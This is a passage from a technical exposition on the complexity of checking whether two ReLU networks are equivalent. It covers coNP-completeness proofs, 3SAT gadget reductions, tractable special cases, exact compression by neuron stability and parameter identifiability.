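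Teuber and colleagues (2024) pruned and retrained small classifiers of particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider and tested the property with 1,600 queries, using thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9999999 and regions of up to three standard deviations around the mean input. They found genuine counterexamples for 1,427 queries and proved the property for 77. Some of the pruned networks had dropped from about 75 percent accuracy to below 40, so at least some of these failures reflect real damage to the network. For some networks, the only proofs came at a threshold of 0.9999999, which Teuber and colleagues call an extremely limited guarantee. Their tool did prove the property at δ = 0.9, in 300 seconds, for a network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons that had been pruned by 10 percent and retrained for one pass through the data.

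## How hard the three questions are

For ReLU networks, all three equivalence questions are coNP-complete. Teuber and colleagues proved this for epsilon-equivalence (2021) and for top-1 equivalence (2024), whose complexity had been unclear. Wurm (2024) proved it for exact equivalence in *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks*, and the construction for top-1 equivalence, with one extra neuron, also proves the exact case. So probably no algorithm can decide any of the three in polynomial time for every pair of networks.

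The proofs are easier to follow for the opposite question, whether a counterexample exists. That question is NP-complete exactly when the equivalence question is coNP-complete. Proving that it is NP-complete means showing that whenever a counterexample exists, there is short evidence of it that can be checked quickly (membership in NP), and that the question is at least as hard as a known NP-complete problem (hardness). Hardness proofs use a reduction, a fast translation of every instance of the known problem into an instance of the new one with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for the new problem would also solve the known one quickly.

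### Single-network verification

The known problem in the epsilon proof concerns one network. Given a ReLU network N, matrices C_1 and C_2 and vectors b_1 and b_2, is there an input x with

C_1 x ≤ b_1 and C_2 N(x) ≤ b_2?

Each row is one linear constraint, on the input or on the output. In a typical instance, the task is to decide whether any input in a box leads to an unsafe output. In 2017, Katz and colleagues presented their solver Reluplex and claimed that this problem is NP-complete.

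Equivalence questions are easy to translate into this form. To look for a violation of epsilon-equivalence in the L-infinity norm, a verifier can use the product network to check, for each output, whether the difference can reach ε or −ε. Comparing two networks is therefore not much harder than verifying one. The reductions below translate verification questions into equivalence questions, which shows that comparing networks is not much easier either.

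### The reduction to epsilon-equivalence

Teuber and colleagues (2021) start from an arbitrary single-network instance and use its network N as R. Their T computes N and adds to the output a quantity that reaches ε if and only if all the constraints hold.

First, T measures how badly x violates each constraint. For the constraint c · z ≤ b, where z is either x or N(x), it computes

s = max(0, c · z − b + ε).

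This is at most ε if the constraint holds and greater than ε if it does not.

Next, T finds the largest of these values with a small ReLU circuit for the maximum of two numbers,

relumax(a, b) = max(0, a + max(0, b − a)).

If b is larger, the inner maximum is b − a and the result is b. Otherwise the inner maximum is 0 and the result is a. The outer maximum has no effect because none of the values is negative. A pyramid of these circuits compares the values in pairs, then compares the larger values from each pair, and so on until one remains. For k constraints it needs k − 1 circuits, so T stays polynomial in size. The last circuit outputs d_max, which is at most ε exactly when every constraint holds.

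Finally, T computes u = max(0, 2ε − d_max) and adds it to each output of N. Since R(x) = N(x), the two networks differ by u(x) in every output, and

u(x) ≥ ε ⇔ 2ε − d_max(x) ≥ ε ⇔ d_max(x) ≤ ε ⇔ x satisfies all the constraints.

An input is thus a counterexample to epsilon-equivalence exactly when it solves the original instance.

For example, let N be the first output of the running network R, so N(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) on the interval from 0 to 2. In this instance, we need an input with N(x) ≥ 0.8, and ε is 0.1. The only output constraint is 0.8 − N(x) ≤ 0, so d_max = max(0, 0.9 − N(x)).

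| x | N(x) | d_max | u = difference between T and R | N(x) ≥ 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | no |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.05 | no |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.2 | yes |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | yes |

If the constraint is instead N(x) ≥ 1.05, the instance has no solution, because N never exceeds 1. The difference is then at most 0.05, and the networks are epsilon-equivalent but not identical.

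Teuber and colleagues do this for the L-infinity norm and note that ε and the added quantity can be adjusted for other norms. Adding u to only the first output is simpler, because the vector of differences is then (u, 0, …, 0), which has length u in L1, L2 and L-infinity.

The reduction relies on the strict definition of epsilon-equivalence. If the definition tolerates a difference of exactly ε, a counterexample needs d_max < ε, so every constraint has to hold with some slack. The reduction then has to start from a version of the problem with strict inequalities, which top-1 equivalence also requires.

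### When a counterexample is short evidence

Membership in NP seems easy to prove, since a counterexample appears to be enough evidence. Katz and colleagues made this argument for single networks, and Teuber and colleagues (2021) made it for pairs.

Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in the argument of Katz and colleagues. The evidence must be short, meaning at most polynomial in the size of the instance, but inputs are real numbers, which may need enormously or even infinitely many digits. In the running example, R and T_0.9 choose different classes everywhere between 7/9 and 0.8. One counterexample in that range is π/4, which has infinitely many digits, but another is 0.79, which takes only two. A proof of membership in NP has to show that if any counterexamples exist, at least one of them is short.

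Their repair uses the activation pattern as evidence instead. The pattern takes one bit per neuron, so it is certainly short. Once it is fixed, only linear conditions remain, and they form a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Any solution to the program is an input of the kind sought, and if such an input exists, its own pattern gives a solvable program.

Teuber and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that the 2021 proof for pairs has the same gap and that the same repair closes it. For epsilon-equivalence in L-infinity, the evidence is a pattern for both networks. For each output i, the checker maximizes R(x)_i − T(x)_i and T(x)_i − R(x)_i over the cell, and it accepts if any maximum reaches ε. This takes 2m linear programs for m outputs. For top-1 equivalence, the checker restricts the cell, for each class k, to inputs where k is a top class of R, and maximizes T(x)_j − T(x)_k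 for every other class j. A positive maximum proves that the networks disagree.

The original idea of using the input was also sound. In *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) derive from their repair that a solvable instance always has a solution of polynomial length. They rely on the standard fact that if a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the length of the program.

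#### The L1 and L2 norms

With the L2 norm, finding the largest difference on a cell is no longer a linear program. Wurm warns that his membership proof fails for such norms because the conditions are no longer linear. But his robustness problems also use the norm to define the input region, and an L2 ball is not a polytope. If the region is a polytope and the L2 norm applies only to the outputs, we can still prove membership by checking the corners of the cells.

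A cell in a bounded region is a polytope, so every point x in it is a weighted average of its vertices v_1, …, v_r, with nonnegative weights λ_1, …, λ_r that add up to 1. On the cell the difference D(x) = R(x) − T(x) is affine, so D(x) is the same weighted average of D(v_1), …, D(v_r). By the triangle inequality,

‖D(x)‖ ≤ λ_1 ‖D(v_1)‖ + … + λ_r ‖D(v_r)‖ ≤ the largest of ‖D(v_1)‖, …, ‖D(v_r)‖.

So, for any norm, if the networks differ by at least ε anywhere in the cell, they also differ by at least ε at one of its vertices.

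A vertex also has a short description. It is the only solution of a system of linear equations, one for each input coordinate, taken from constraints that hold with equality there. By Cramer's rule, each coordinate of the vertex is a quotient of two determinants, and the length of a determinant is polynomial in the length of its entries. A checker can therefore take a vertex as evidence, run both networks on it in exact fractions and, for L2, compare the sum of the squared differences with ε² to avoid the square root.

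The argument needs a bounded region. On the half-line x ≥ 0, for example, the networks 2x and x agree at the only vertex, x = 0, but their difference grows without bound as x increases.

### Why top-1 equivalence needs strict inequalities

An attempt to reuse the epsilon proof for classes runs into ties. For a single-network instance, let d* be the largest violation of any constraint,

d*(x) = the largest entry of C_1 x − b_1 and C_2 N(x) − b_2,

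so that x is a solution exactly when d*(x) ≤ 0. Let R always choose the first class, and let T have the scores (d*, −d*). T prefers the second class when d* is negative. But when d* is exactly 0 its scores tie, and under the definition that Teuber and colleagues (2024) use, the tie counts as agreement because R's class is still among T's top classes.

Some instances only have solutions with d* = 0. For the network N from the table, the constraint N(x) ≥ 1 holds for every x between 1 and 2, but only with equality. T would tie on that whole interval, and the pair would count as equivalent even though the instance has solutions.

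Under a fixed tie-break this problem disappears. If ties go to the second output, T chooses the second class exactly when d* ≤ 0, and the ordinary single-network problem reduces to top-1 equivalence directly. If ties go to the first, swapping the two outputs in both networks has the same effect. Only the more lenient definition needs a hard problem with strict inequalities, in which a solution must satisfy

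C_1 x < b_1 and C_2 N(x) < b_2.

Teuber and colleagues therefore first prove that this strict problem is NP-complete. The proof of membership in NP adds one variable, δ ≥ 0, to the linear program. Given an activation pattern, the checker adds δ to the smaller side of every strict inequality, replaces "less than" with "at most", and maximizes δ. The pattern contains a solution exactly when the maximum is positive. The same method proves membership for top-1 equivalence with a fixed tie-break, where some comparisons between scores are strict and others are not.

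### Writing a formula as a network

Teuber and colleagues show that the strict problem is hard by reducing 3SAT to it, as Katz and colleagues had done for the ordinary problem. 3SAT is a standard NP-complete problem, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. The formula is made of clauses joined by "and". Each clause joins three literals by "or", and a literal is a variable or its negation.

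With 1 for true and 0 for false, three small networks (known as gadgets) imitate the logical operations:

Neg(a) = 1 − a

Or(a, b, c) = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

And(a_1, …, a_q) = a_1 + … + a_q

Or returns 1 if at least one of its three literals is 1, and 0 otherwise. For a formula with q clauses, let h be the And of all the clause values. Then h equals q exactly when the assignment satisfies every clause.

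The inputs of a network are real numbers, however, and fractional inputs can make every clause return 1 even when the formula is never true. For example, the formula "(a or a or a) and (not a or not a or not a)" is never true, but at a = 0.5 the literals in each clause add up to 1.5, so both clauses return 1 and h reaches 2. The reduction therefore needs another gadget that keeps the inputs close to 0 or 1.

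Katz and colleagues proposed ReLU(η − a) + ReLU(a + η − 1) for a small constant η, with the requirement that the result lie between 0 and η. As Sälzer and Lange (2021) showed, every a between 0 and 1 meets this requirement, including 0.5, so the gadget excludes nothing. They replaced it with

ReLU(1/2 − a) + ReLU(a − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is 0 only at a = 0 and a = 1. Requiring the value 0 repairs the original proof, but it is an equation, and the strict problem does not allow equations.

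Teuber and colleagues (2024) solve this with two gadgets and a constant η smaller than 1/(q + 3). The first, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), forces each input into the interval from 0 to 1, because strict inequalities can't describe a closed interval. (It is the same function as the first output of the running network R.) The second is

Bool°(a) = η − a + ReLU(2a − 1).

Bool°(a) equals η − a when a is at most 1/2, and η − (1 − a) when a is larger. This is η minus the distance from a to the nearer of 0 and 1, so the strict constraint Bool°(a) > 0 keeps a within η of one of them.

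The values are now only approximately true or false, so we compare h with a threshold. A clause with at least one true literal returns more than 1 − η, and a clause with three false literals returns less than 3η. If the assignment satisfies all q clauses, h is above q(1 − η). If it fails any of them, h is below (q − 1) + 3η. We chose η so that η(q + 3) < 1, which makes the second bound smaller than the first. The constraint h > q(1 − η) therefore holds for exactly the satisfying assignments.

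In the example above, q is 2, η can be 0.1, and the threshold is 1.8. At a = 0.5, Bool° is −0.4, so this input is no longer allowed. At a = 0.05, the first clause returns 0.15 and the second returns 1, so h is 1.15, which is below the threshold.

The published encoding also requires h < q, which is a mistake. A clause with two true literals returns exactly 1, so h can equal q. For the single clause "(a or a or a)", the extra constraint leaves no solution, even though the clause is true when a is true. The fix is to drop the constraint, which is safe because h cannot exceed q.

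#### The final pair of networks

The rest of the top-1 proof is short. Starting from any strict instance, a pyramid of the gadget a + ReLU(b − a), which returns the larger of a and b, computes d*. The two networks are

R(x) = (N(x)_1 + 1, N(x)_1 − 1)

T(x) = (d*(x), −d*(x)).

R always predicts the first class. T predicts the second exactly when d* < −d*, that is, when d* < 0, which means that x satisfies every strict constraint. The networks therefore predict different classes exactly at the solutions of the instance.

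For the strict constraint N(x) > 0.8 from the running example, d* is 0.8 − N(x). At x = 0.9, T has the scores (−0.1, 0.1) and chooses the second class, so 0.9 is a counterexample. For N(x) > 1, d* is never negative. T's scores tie for x between 1 and 2, but T never prefers the second class, which is correct because the strict instance has no solution.

The term N(x)_1 in R does not affect R's top-1 class, so R could be replaced by the constant (1, −1). Even checking whether T always predicts the first class is therefore as hard as deciding top-1 equivalence in general.

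### Exact equivalence

The same d* shows that exact equivalence is coNP-hard. Let T have the single output ReLU(−d*(x)), and let R be the network that outputs 0 for every input. T's output is nonzero exactly where d* is negative, so T and R compute the same function exactly when the strict instance has no solution. Exact equivalence is also in coNP, by the same argument as before, with an activation pattern as the evidence and a linear program that checks for a nonzero difference in some output. The problem is hard even when the region is a box, because the networks that encode formulas force their inputs into the interval from 0 to 1.

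Wurm's result is for two networks that must agree on all real inputs, without restriction to a region. His proof also ends in a comparison with the zero network, but uses robustness as an intermediate step. He first encodes 3SAT as a question about how much one network's output can change between two inputs. He then builds a second network that outputs the amount by which this change exceeds the permitted limit, so the first network is robust exactly when the second outputs zero everywhere.

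His encoding of 3SAT restricts each input x to the interval from 0 to 1 and represents the variable by 2 · ReLU(x − 1/2) and its negation by 2 · ReLU(1/2 − x). At most one of these is positive (both are 0 at x = 1/2), so a fraction cannot count as both true and false, and the encoding needs no gadget to keep the inputs near 0 and 1. Each clause adds up its three literals and caps the sum at 1. Let w be the total over all q clauses. If some assignment satisfies the formula, w reaches q. Otherwise, at every input at least one clause has all three literals equal to 0, so w never exceeds q − 1.

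This gap gives a more direct route than Wurm's own. Consider the network

g(x) = ReLU(w(x) − q + 1/2).

The function g is 0 everywhere if no assignment satisfies the formula, and reaches 1/2 if one does. Multiplying g by 2ε gives a function that either is 0 everywhere or reaches ε, which provides another hardness proof for epsilon-equivalence. A large tolerance does not make the worst case easier, because multiplying g by a million shows that it is hard even to tell identical networks from networks that differ by 500,000 at some input. An algorithm that always estimated the largest difference to within a fixed factor would have to return 0 for the identical pairs and a positive number for the others, so no such algorithm can run in polynomial time unless P = NP.

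The problem is still hard in the worst case when R and T closely resemble each other. If the original network is τ · g for some small positive weight τ, and pruning sets τ to 0, the two networks have the same architecture and differ in a single weight. Deciding whether they compute the same function is still as hard as deciding whether the formula has a satisfying assignment.

Wurm proves a similar result for deleting neurons. Deciding whether a network computes the same function without a given set of hidden neurons is as hard as deciding exact equivalence, even when the set contains only one neuron. Testing neurons individually can also miss sets that can be deleted together. In Wurm's example, a network with two identical neurons computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) = 0. Deleting both neurons leaves the function unchanged, but deleting only one changes it.

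Deciding whether a network is minimal, meaning that no network with fewer neurons computes the same function, is a different problem. Refuting minimality requires finding a smaller network and proving it equivalent. Wurm shows that the problem is in Π₂P, a class that contains both NP and coNP, but leaves open whether it is among the hardest problems in that class.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

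Completeness results describe the worst instances of a problem. The reductions produce networks that encode logical formulas, so they do not show how hard it is to compare a trained network with its compressed version. Results on which restrictions remove the hardness are more useful to practitioners.

Simplifying the architecture does little to reduce the difficulty. Sälzer and Lange (2022) show that single-network verification remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, even if each input only has to lie between 0 and 1. It also remains NP-hard if every weight and bias has one of only three values, such as −1, 0 and 1.

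Sälzer and Lange observe that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU neurons is bounded by a constant, because the number of activation patterns to try is then also bounded by a constant. On a given input region, only the unstable neurons, which are active for some inputs and inactive for others, count toward this number.

#### Few inputs

A small number of inputs also limits the number of cells. Suppose R and T each have one hidden layer, with n neurons between them, and the input has d coordinates. Each neuron changes state along a hyperplane, which is a point for d = 1 and a line for d = 2. In d dimensions, n hyperplanes divide the space into at most

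C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n hyperplanes. For fixed d this grows like n^d, which is polynomial in n. With 18 neurons and two inputs, there are at most 1 + 18 + 153 = 172 cells, although the neurons have 262,144 conceivable patterns.

The same counting argument applies to each layer of a deeper network. On each cell of the first layer, the pre-activations of the second are affine, so the same bound limits the number of pieces their hyperplanes cut that cell into. With L hidden layers of n neurons each, the bound on the total number of cells grows like n^(dL), which is polynomial in the width n if the input dimension d and the depth L are fixed. An algorithm can construct the cells by adding one neuron at a time and using linear programs to find which cells it cuts. All three equivalence questions then take polynomial time.

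The exponent is still a serious obstacle. With five inputs, as in the ACAS networks, and 100 neurons in a single layer, the bound is about 79 million cells. That is far below 2^100 but still leaves many linear programs to solve, and a second layer of the same size squares the bound. With 64 inputs, as for a small image of a digit, the bound has no practical value.

Parameterized complexity studies how running time depends on one quantity, such as the input dimension, separately from instance size. It can therefore address whether a better algorithm could avoid an exponent that grows with the input dimension. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives hardness results of this kind for network verification and for deciding whether one zonotope (the affine image of a box) lies inside another.

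Depth must also be fixed, because narrow networks can have very many cells if they are deep. On the interval from 0 to 1, the function 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying it twice gives two such peaks and four linear pieces, and each further application doubles both numbers. Ten layers of two neurons each produce 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 neurons in one layer produce at most 21. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) finds that verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks with only four neurons per layer, even when the verifier may ignore violations below a fixed size.

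### Other kinds of network

The membership argument extends to any piecewise linear activation function, as both Sälzer and Lange (2022) and Wurm show. One such function is the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to 0. For these functions, the evidence consists of which linear piece each neuron uses, rather than whether the neuron is on or off.

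Teuber and colleagues (2024) prove that finding a counterexample to delta-top-1 equivalence is NP-hard for thresholds above 1/2, but they do not show that the problem is in NP. The earlier argument for membership in NP does not apply because the confidence condition uses softmax, which contains exponentials, so a linear program can no longer check an activation pattern.

For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid and tanh, even evaluating the network exactly is a problem. Wurm notes that the outputs may not be algebraic numbers, and that a computer may be unable to determine which of two outputs is larger. With an activation function similar to the exponential, the question might be as hard as Tarski's exponential function problem, and nobody knows whether that problem is decidable. A tolerance makes the question easier, because approximate values are enough if the verifier only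 has to recognize violations to within a margin. *Iterated Narrow Networks* uses this to prove NP-completeness for some networks whose activation function a computer can approximate in polynomial time.

Fixed-point arithmetic makes membership easy to prove, because every input is a short string of bits and can itself serve as evidence. The problem remains hard as long as the number format can represent the values in the formula gadgets. If the inputs can only be 0 or 1, Neg, Or and And encode 3SAT without any other gadgets.

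A recurrent network applies the same layers repeatedly. For a fixed number of steps, it can be unrolled into an ordinary network with one copy of the layers per step, so the results still apply if the size of the instance grows with the number of steps. If the number of steps is only written in binary, the unrolled network can be exponentially larger than the instance, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* leaves the complexity of this case open.

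Attention layers multiply activations together and apply softmax, so fixing the state of each ReLU does not make a transformer affine, and the membership argument fails. The hardness result still holds for any transformer design that contains ReLU layers and whose attention weights can be set so that attention contributes nothing.

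## Establishing exact equivalence

Deciding exact equivalence is coNP-complete, but many equivalent pairs are easy to recognize because the two networks differ only by a change of weights that cannot affect the function they compute.

### Rules that preserve the function

The neurons of a hidden layer can come in any order. Swapping two of them means swapping two rows of the layer's weight matrix and bias vector, along with the matching columns of the next weight matrix. The next layer then adds up the same terms in a different order:

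3 · ReLU(x + 1) + 5 · ReLU(2x − 1) = 5 · ReLU(2x − 1) + 3 · ReLU(x + 1).

Neurons also have no fixed scale. For every positive number λ, ReLU(λz) = λ · ReLU(z), so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ changes nothing. With the factors 2 and 0.25, the first output of the running network R becomes

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = 0.5 · ReLU(2x) − 4 · ReLU(0.25x − 0.25).

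The factor has to be positive, because ReLU(−z) is on where ReLU(z) is off.

Reordering and scaling preserve the function on all inputs. Two further rules depend on the input region. A neuron that is off throughout the region contributes nothing and can go. For x between 0 and 2,

2 · ReLU(x + 1) + 7 · ReLU(x − 3) = 2 · ReLU(x + 1),

because x − 3 is never above −1. At x = 4, outside the region, the two sides differ by 7.

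Neurons that are on throughout the region can sometimes merge. Their ReLUs have no effect, so their outputs are affine functions of the layer's inputs, and one neuron may be computable from the others. For x between 0 and 2, both x + 1 and 2x + 3 are positive, and 2x + 3 = 2(x + 1) + 1. Therefore

4 · ReLU(x + 1) + 5 · ReLU(2x + 3) = 14 · ReLU(x + 1) + 5.

Reordering and scaling give a quick test for two networks of the same shape. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) treats two sets of weights as equivalent if these two operations turn one into the other. To check this, divide each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the length of its weight vector, multiply its outgoing weights by the same length, and sort the neurons of each layer by their weights. If the results match, the networks agree on every input. (Neurons with identical incoming weights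 and biases should be merged first, since their order would be ambiguous.)

If the results don't match, the networks may still be equivalent. R has the hidden neurons ReLU(x) and ReLU(x − 1), while T_1 has ReLU(1 − x). None of the four rules can turn x − 1 into 1 − x, because none reverses the sign of a neuron's weights. The two networks are nevertheless equal on the region from 0 to 2, by the identity ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). For x ≥ 0,

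ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) = x − (x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

### Lossless compression

Before removing or merging neurons, an engineer has to know which ones are stable. This is easy in the first hidden layer when the input domain is a box, because the signs of an affine function's weights determine where on the box it is largest and smallest. In later layers, the inputs to a neuron depend on each other, so simple bounds may be too loose to show that it is stable.

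*Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Yu and colleagues, 2021) finds all the stable neurons with one mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Earlier methods solved separate problems for each neuron. Serra and colleagues noticed that these problems overlap heavily, and that two inputs are enough to prove a neuron unstable, one that turns it on and one that turns it off.

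The ISA algorithm first runs the training data through the network and lists the states, on or off, that each neuron has not yet taken. The mixed-integer program then looks for an input in the region that produces as many of these states as possible. ISA removes those states from the list and repeats the search until the solver proves that no input in the region can produce any of the remaining ones. The neurons with states still on the list are then known to be stable. The solver does not need to find the best input at each step, since any input that produces an unseen state shortens the list.

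ISA can miss a stable neuron whose pre-activation reaches exactly zero. On the region from 0 to 2, the pre-activation of the neuron ReLU(x) in R is never negative, but the encoding allows the neuron to count as off at x = 0. The program would find this "off" state, so ISA would leave the neuron unmerged. The compressed network would be larger than necessary but still exactly equivalent to the original.

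A second algorithm then rewrites the network layer by layer. It deletes the neurons that are always off. Among those that are always on, it keeps a largest possible set with linearly independent weight vectors and removes the rest. Serra and colleagues prove that adjusting the next layer's weights and biases can compensate exactly for this removal. In a first hidden layer with five inputs, for example, at most five always-on neurons remain. If every neuron in a hidden layer is stable, the algorithm merges the whole layer into the next one, and if every neuron in the layer is always off, the network is constant on the region. If the solver and the code are correct, the rewritten network matches the original on the region except for rounding differences, so it needs no separate equivalence check.

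Serra and colleagues tested fully connected classifiers on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs in 10 or 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). The networks ranged from two hidden layers of 100 neurons to two of 800 or five of 100, and the region for the digits allowed every pixel to vary between 0 and 1. How much could be removed depended mainly on training. With ordinary training, almost nothing could. An L1 penalty, which charges the network for the total absolute size of its weights, made many more neurons stable. For digit classifiers with two layers of 100 neurons, the averages were:

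| L1 penalty | Test accuracy | Neurons removed | Connections removed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.92% | 0% | 0% | 3.4 s |
| 0.0001 | 98.12% | 3.4% | 6% | 3.5 s |
| 0.0002 | 97.91% | 18% | 31% | 3.5 s |
| 0.0003 | 97.64% | 24% | 40% | 3.8 s |

A penalty of 0.0002 thus made nearly a third of the connections removable with almost no loss of accuracy. In sufficiently large digit classifiers, about 20 percent of the neurons and 40 percent of the connections could be removed with accuracy unchanged. On CIFAR-10, up to 56 percent of the connections could be removed.

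Serra and colleagues report median speed-ups over the previous method of 83 times on MNIST, 183 times on CIFAR-10 and 137 times on CIFAR-100. But they stopped enlarging the MNIST classifiers once most runs exceeded three hours, and they say the method does not apply to very large networks. Narrowing the region by limiting the sum of all pixel values to the range seen in the data reduced the average running time by 17.7 percent among the runs that finished.

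Treating a neuron as stable if the training data never changed its state would take far less computation than running the solver. When Serra and colleagues tried this, the test data contradicted only about 1 percent of these judgements. This is a good approximation but not a proof, because it again relies on a finite sample.

Exact compression can also remove connections that magnitude pruning would keep. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights first, but Serra and colleagues proved that some connections with large weights could be removed without changing the network's output. Magnitude pruning would have deleted some of these only with its cutoff at the 99th percentile. Even a large weight has no effect if it multiplies the output of a neuron that never turns on.

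### When a function determines its weights

The rules above produce equivalent networks. The converse question is whether two networks that compute the same function must have weights related by these rules. If they must, sorting and comparing weights would also prove that two networks compute different functions.

A network is identifiable if every network of the same architecture that computes the same function can be obtained from it by reordering and positive scaling. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) reviews earlier results of this kind. Phuong and Lampert (2020) studied architectures whose layers never get wider from input to output, with at least two neurons in the input and hidden layers. They proved that each such architecture has an open set of weights that the function determines up to reordering and positive scaling, provided the other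 weights that could compute the same function are also generic, which excludes a negligible set of special cases. A set of weights is open if any sufficiently small change to weights in the set stays inside it. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) proved related results for architectures whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input.

Grillo and Montúfar require only two inputs and two neurons in every hidden layer, and they allow the competing network to have any weights as long as its architecture is the same. They build on Rolnick and Kording's method for reconstructing a network from its function. Each neuron changes state along a boundary in the input space, where the function usually has a crease. First-layer boundaries are straight, while later ones bend where they cross the boundaries of earlier neurons. The method can therefore recover the weights up to scale from the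 creases, and the order of the layers from the bends. It requires that the boundaries be visible in the output and that those of neighbouring layers cross. With a single input, as in the running example, the boundaries are isolated points and cannot cross.

The result also determines the maximum number of independent ways that small weight changes can change the function. For these architectures, this maximum is the number of weights and biases minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron has one free scaling factor. A network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 weights and biases, so the maximum is 13 − 3 = 10.

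However, an open set may be a small part of the space of all weights. *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) found that the amount of redundancy varies from one set of weights to another within the same architecture. Redundancies beyond reordering and scaling are known as hidden symmetries. Some come from superfluous neurons. For example, the second-layer neuron ReLU(−ReLU(x) − 1) outputs zero for every x, so its outgoing weights can take any value. Hidden symmetries can remain even when there are no superfluous neurons. Grillo and Montúfar construct open sets of networks in which no layer can be made narrower without changing the function, but hidden symmetries still allow the weights to vary continuously.

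If R is known to be identifiable and T has the same architecture, a mismatch after sorting proves that the functions differ somewhere, but possibly only outside the input region, because identifiability concerns the function on all inputs. A network with fewer neurons in some layer and no more in any other also cannot equal an identifiable R on all inputs. If it did, one could add the missing neurons to the smaller network with outgoing weights of 0 and arbitrary incoming weights, which would give many unrelated networks for the same function. Any exact compression of such an R is therefore possible only because the inputs are restricted to the region.

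Identifiability is consistent with the hardness results because the reductions produce networks that may be zero everywhere, and infinitely many choices of weights compute the zero function.

#### Rewriting networks as logical formulas

Comparing weights is not enough when the networks have different depths. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

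ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for every real x.

The left side is the first output of T_1 with another ReLU applied, and the right side is the first output of R. The left side has two hidden layers and the right side has one, so no sequence of changes within single layers can turn one into the other.

Zhang and Bölcskei find a complete set of rules in Łukasiewicz logic, which allows every truth value between 0 and 1. Its basic operations are

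not x = 1 − x

x or y = min(1, x + y)

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

All three are piecewise linear, and ReLU networks can compute them. Conversely, a network with integer weights and biases whose inputs and output lie between 0 and 1 can be translated into a formula, under a mild technical condition. By Chang's theorem, if two formulas have the same value for every input, finitely many applications of the logic's axioms turn one into the other. Two such networks are therefore equivalent on the unit cube exactly when the axioms can turn one network's formula into the other's. Additional axioms extend the result to real weights and to any box.

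One of their examples removes a redundant branch from a network with two inputs. The branch computes "(not x and y) and (x and not y)". Regrouping the terms gives "x and not x", which is always 0, so the branch can be removed. In terms of neurons, the branch computes ReLU(|x − y| − 1), which is 0 on the unit square because x and y cannot differ by more than 1 there. Outside the square it can be nonzero. For example, it is 2 at the input (3, 0).

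The theorem guarantees that a derivation exists but does not make equivalence easy to decide. A derivation proves that two networks are equivalent, so if every equivalent pair had a short one, equivalence would be in NP as well as coNP. A coNP-complete problem can be in NP only if NP = coNP, which most researchers doubt.

### Comparing coefficients cell by cell

A complete test can compare the functions directly, one cell at a time, without determining how the weights are related. If a cell is full-dimensional, meaning that it contains a ball of the d-dimensional input space, then R and T agree on the whole cell exactly when their affine maps there, A_R x + a_R and A_T x + a_T, satisfy A_R = A_T and a_R = a_T. If any coefficient differs, the inputs in the cell where the networks agree all lie in a lower-dimensional set, such as a line in the plane, which cannot fill the cell.

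The coefficients come from the weights. Let S_i be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each neuron of hidden layer i that is on in the cell and a 0 for each that is off. Then

A_R = W_L S_(L−1) W_(L−1) … S_1 W_1,

and a_R = R(p) − A_R p for any point p in the cell.

Evaluating the networks at d + 1 points of the cell is an alternative, as long as the points are affinely independent, meaning that no hyperplane contains all of them. For one input, these are two different points, and for two inputs, three points that do not lie on a line. Every input x is then a combination λ_0 p_0 + … + λ_d p_d of the points, with coefficients that add up to 1. Since the difference D = R − T is affine on the cell,

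D(x) = λ_0 D(p_0) + … + λ_d D(p_d),

which is 0 if the networks agree at all d + 1 points. The points must come from the same cell, because otherwise D need not be affine between them.

If the region is full-dimensional, the test can ignore cells of lower dimension, because both networks are continuous and the full-dimensional cells cover the region, including their shared borders. If the region is flat, for example because one input is fixed, requiring all the coefficients to match is too strict. The functions x_1 and x_1 + x_2 have different coefficients but agree wherever x_2 = 0. On a region of dimension k, the networks are equivalent exactly when they agree at k + 1 affinely independent points in each k-dimensional cell.

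Once a cell is known, this comparison takes less computation than solving the linear programs that epsilon and top-1 equivalence require. Most of the computation goes into finding all the cells.

#### R and T_1 on different regions

For the running pair, the second outputs are always equal, so only the first outputs need comparing. Including negative inputs adds one cell to the two from before:

| Cell | R | T_1 | T_0.9 |
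|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 0 | 0 | x | 0.1 + 0.9x |
| 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 | x | x | 0.1 + 0.9x |
| x ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

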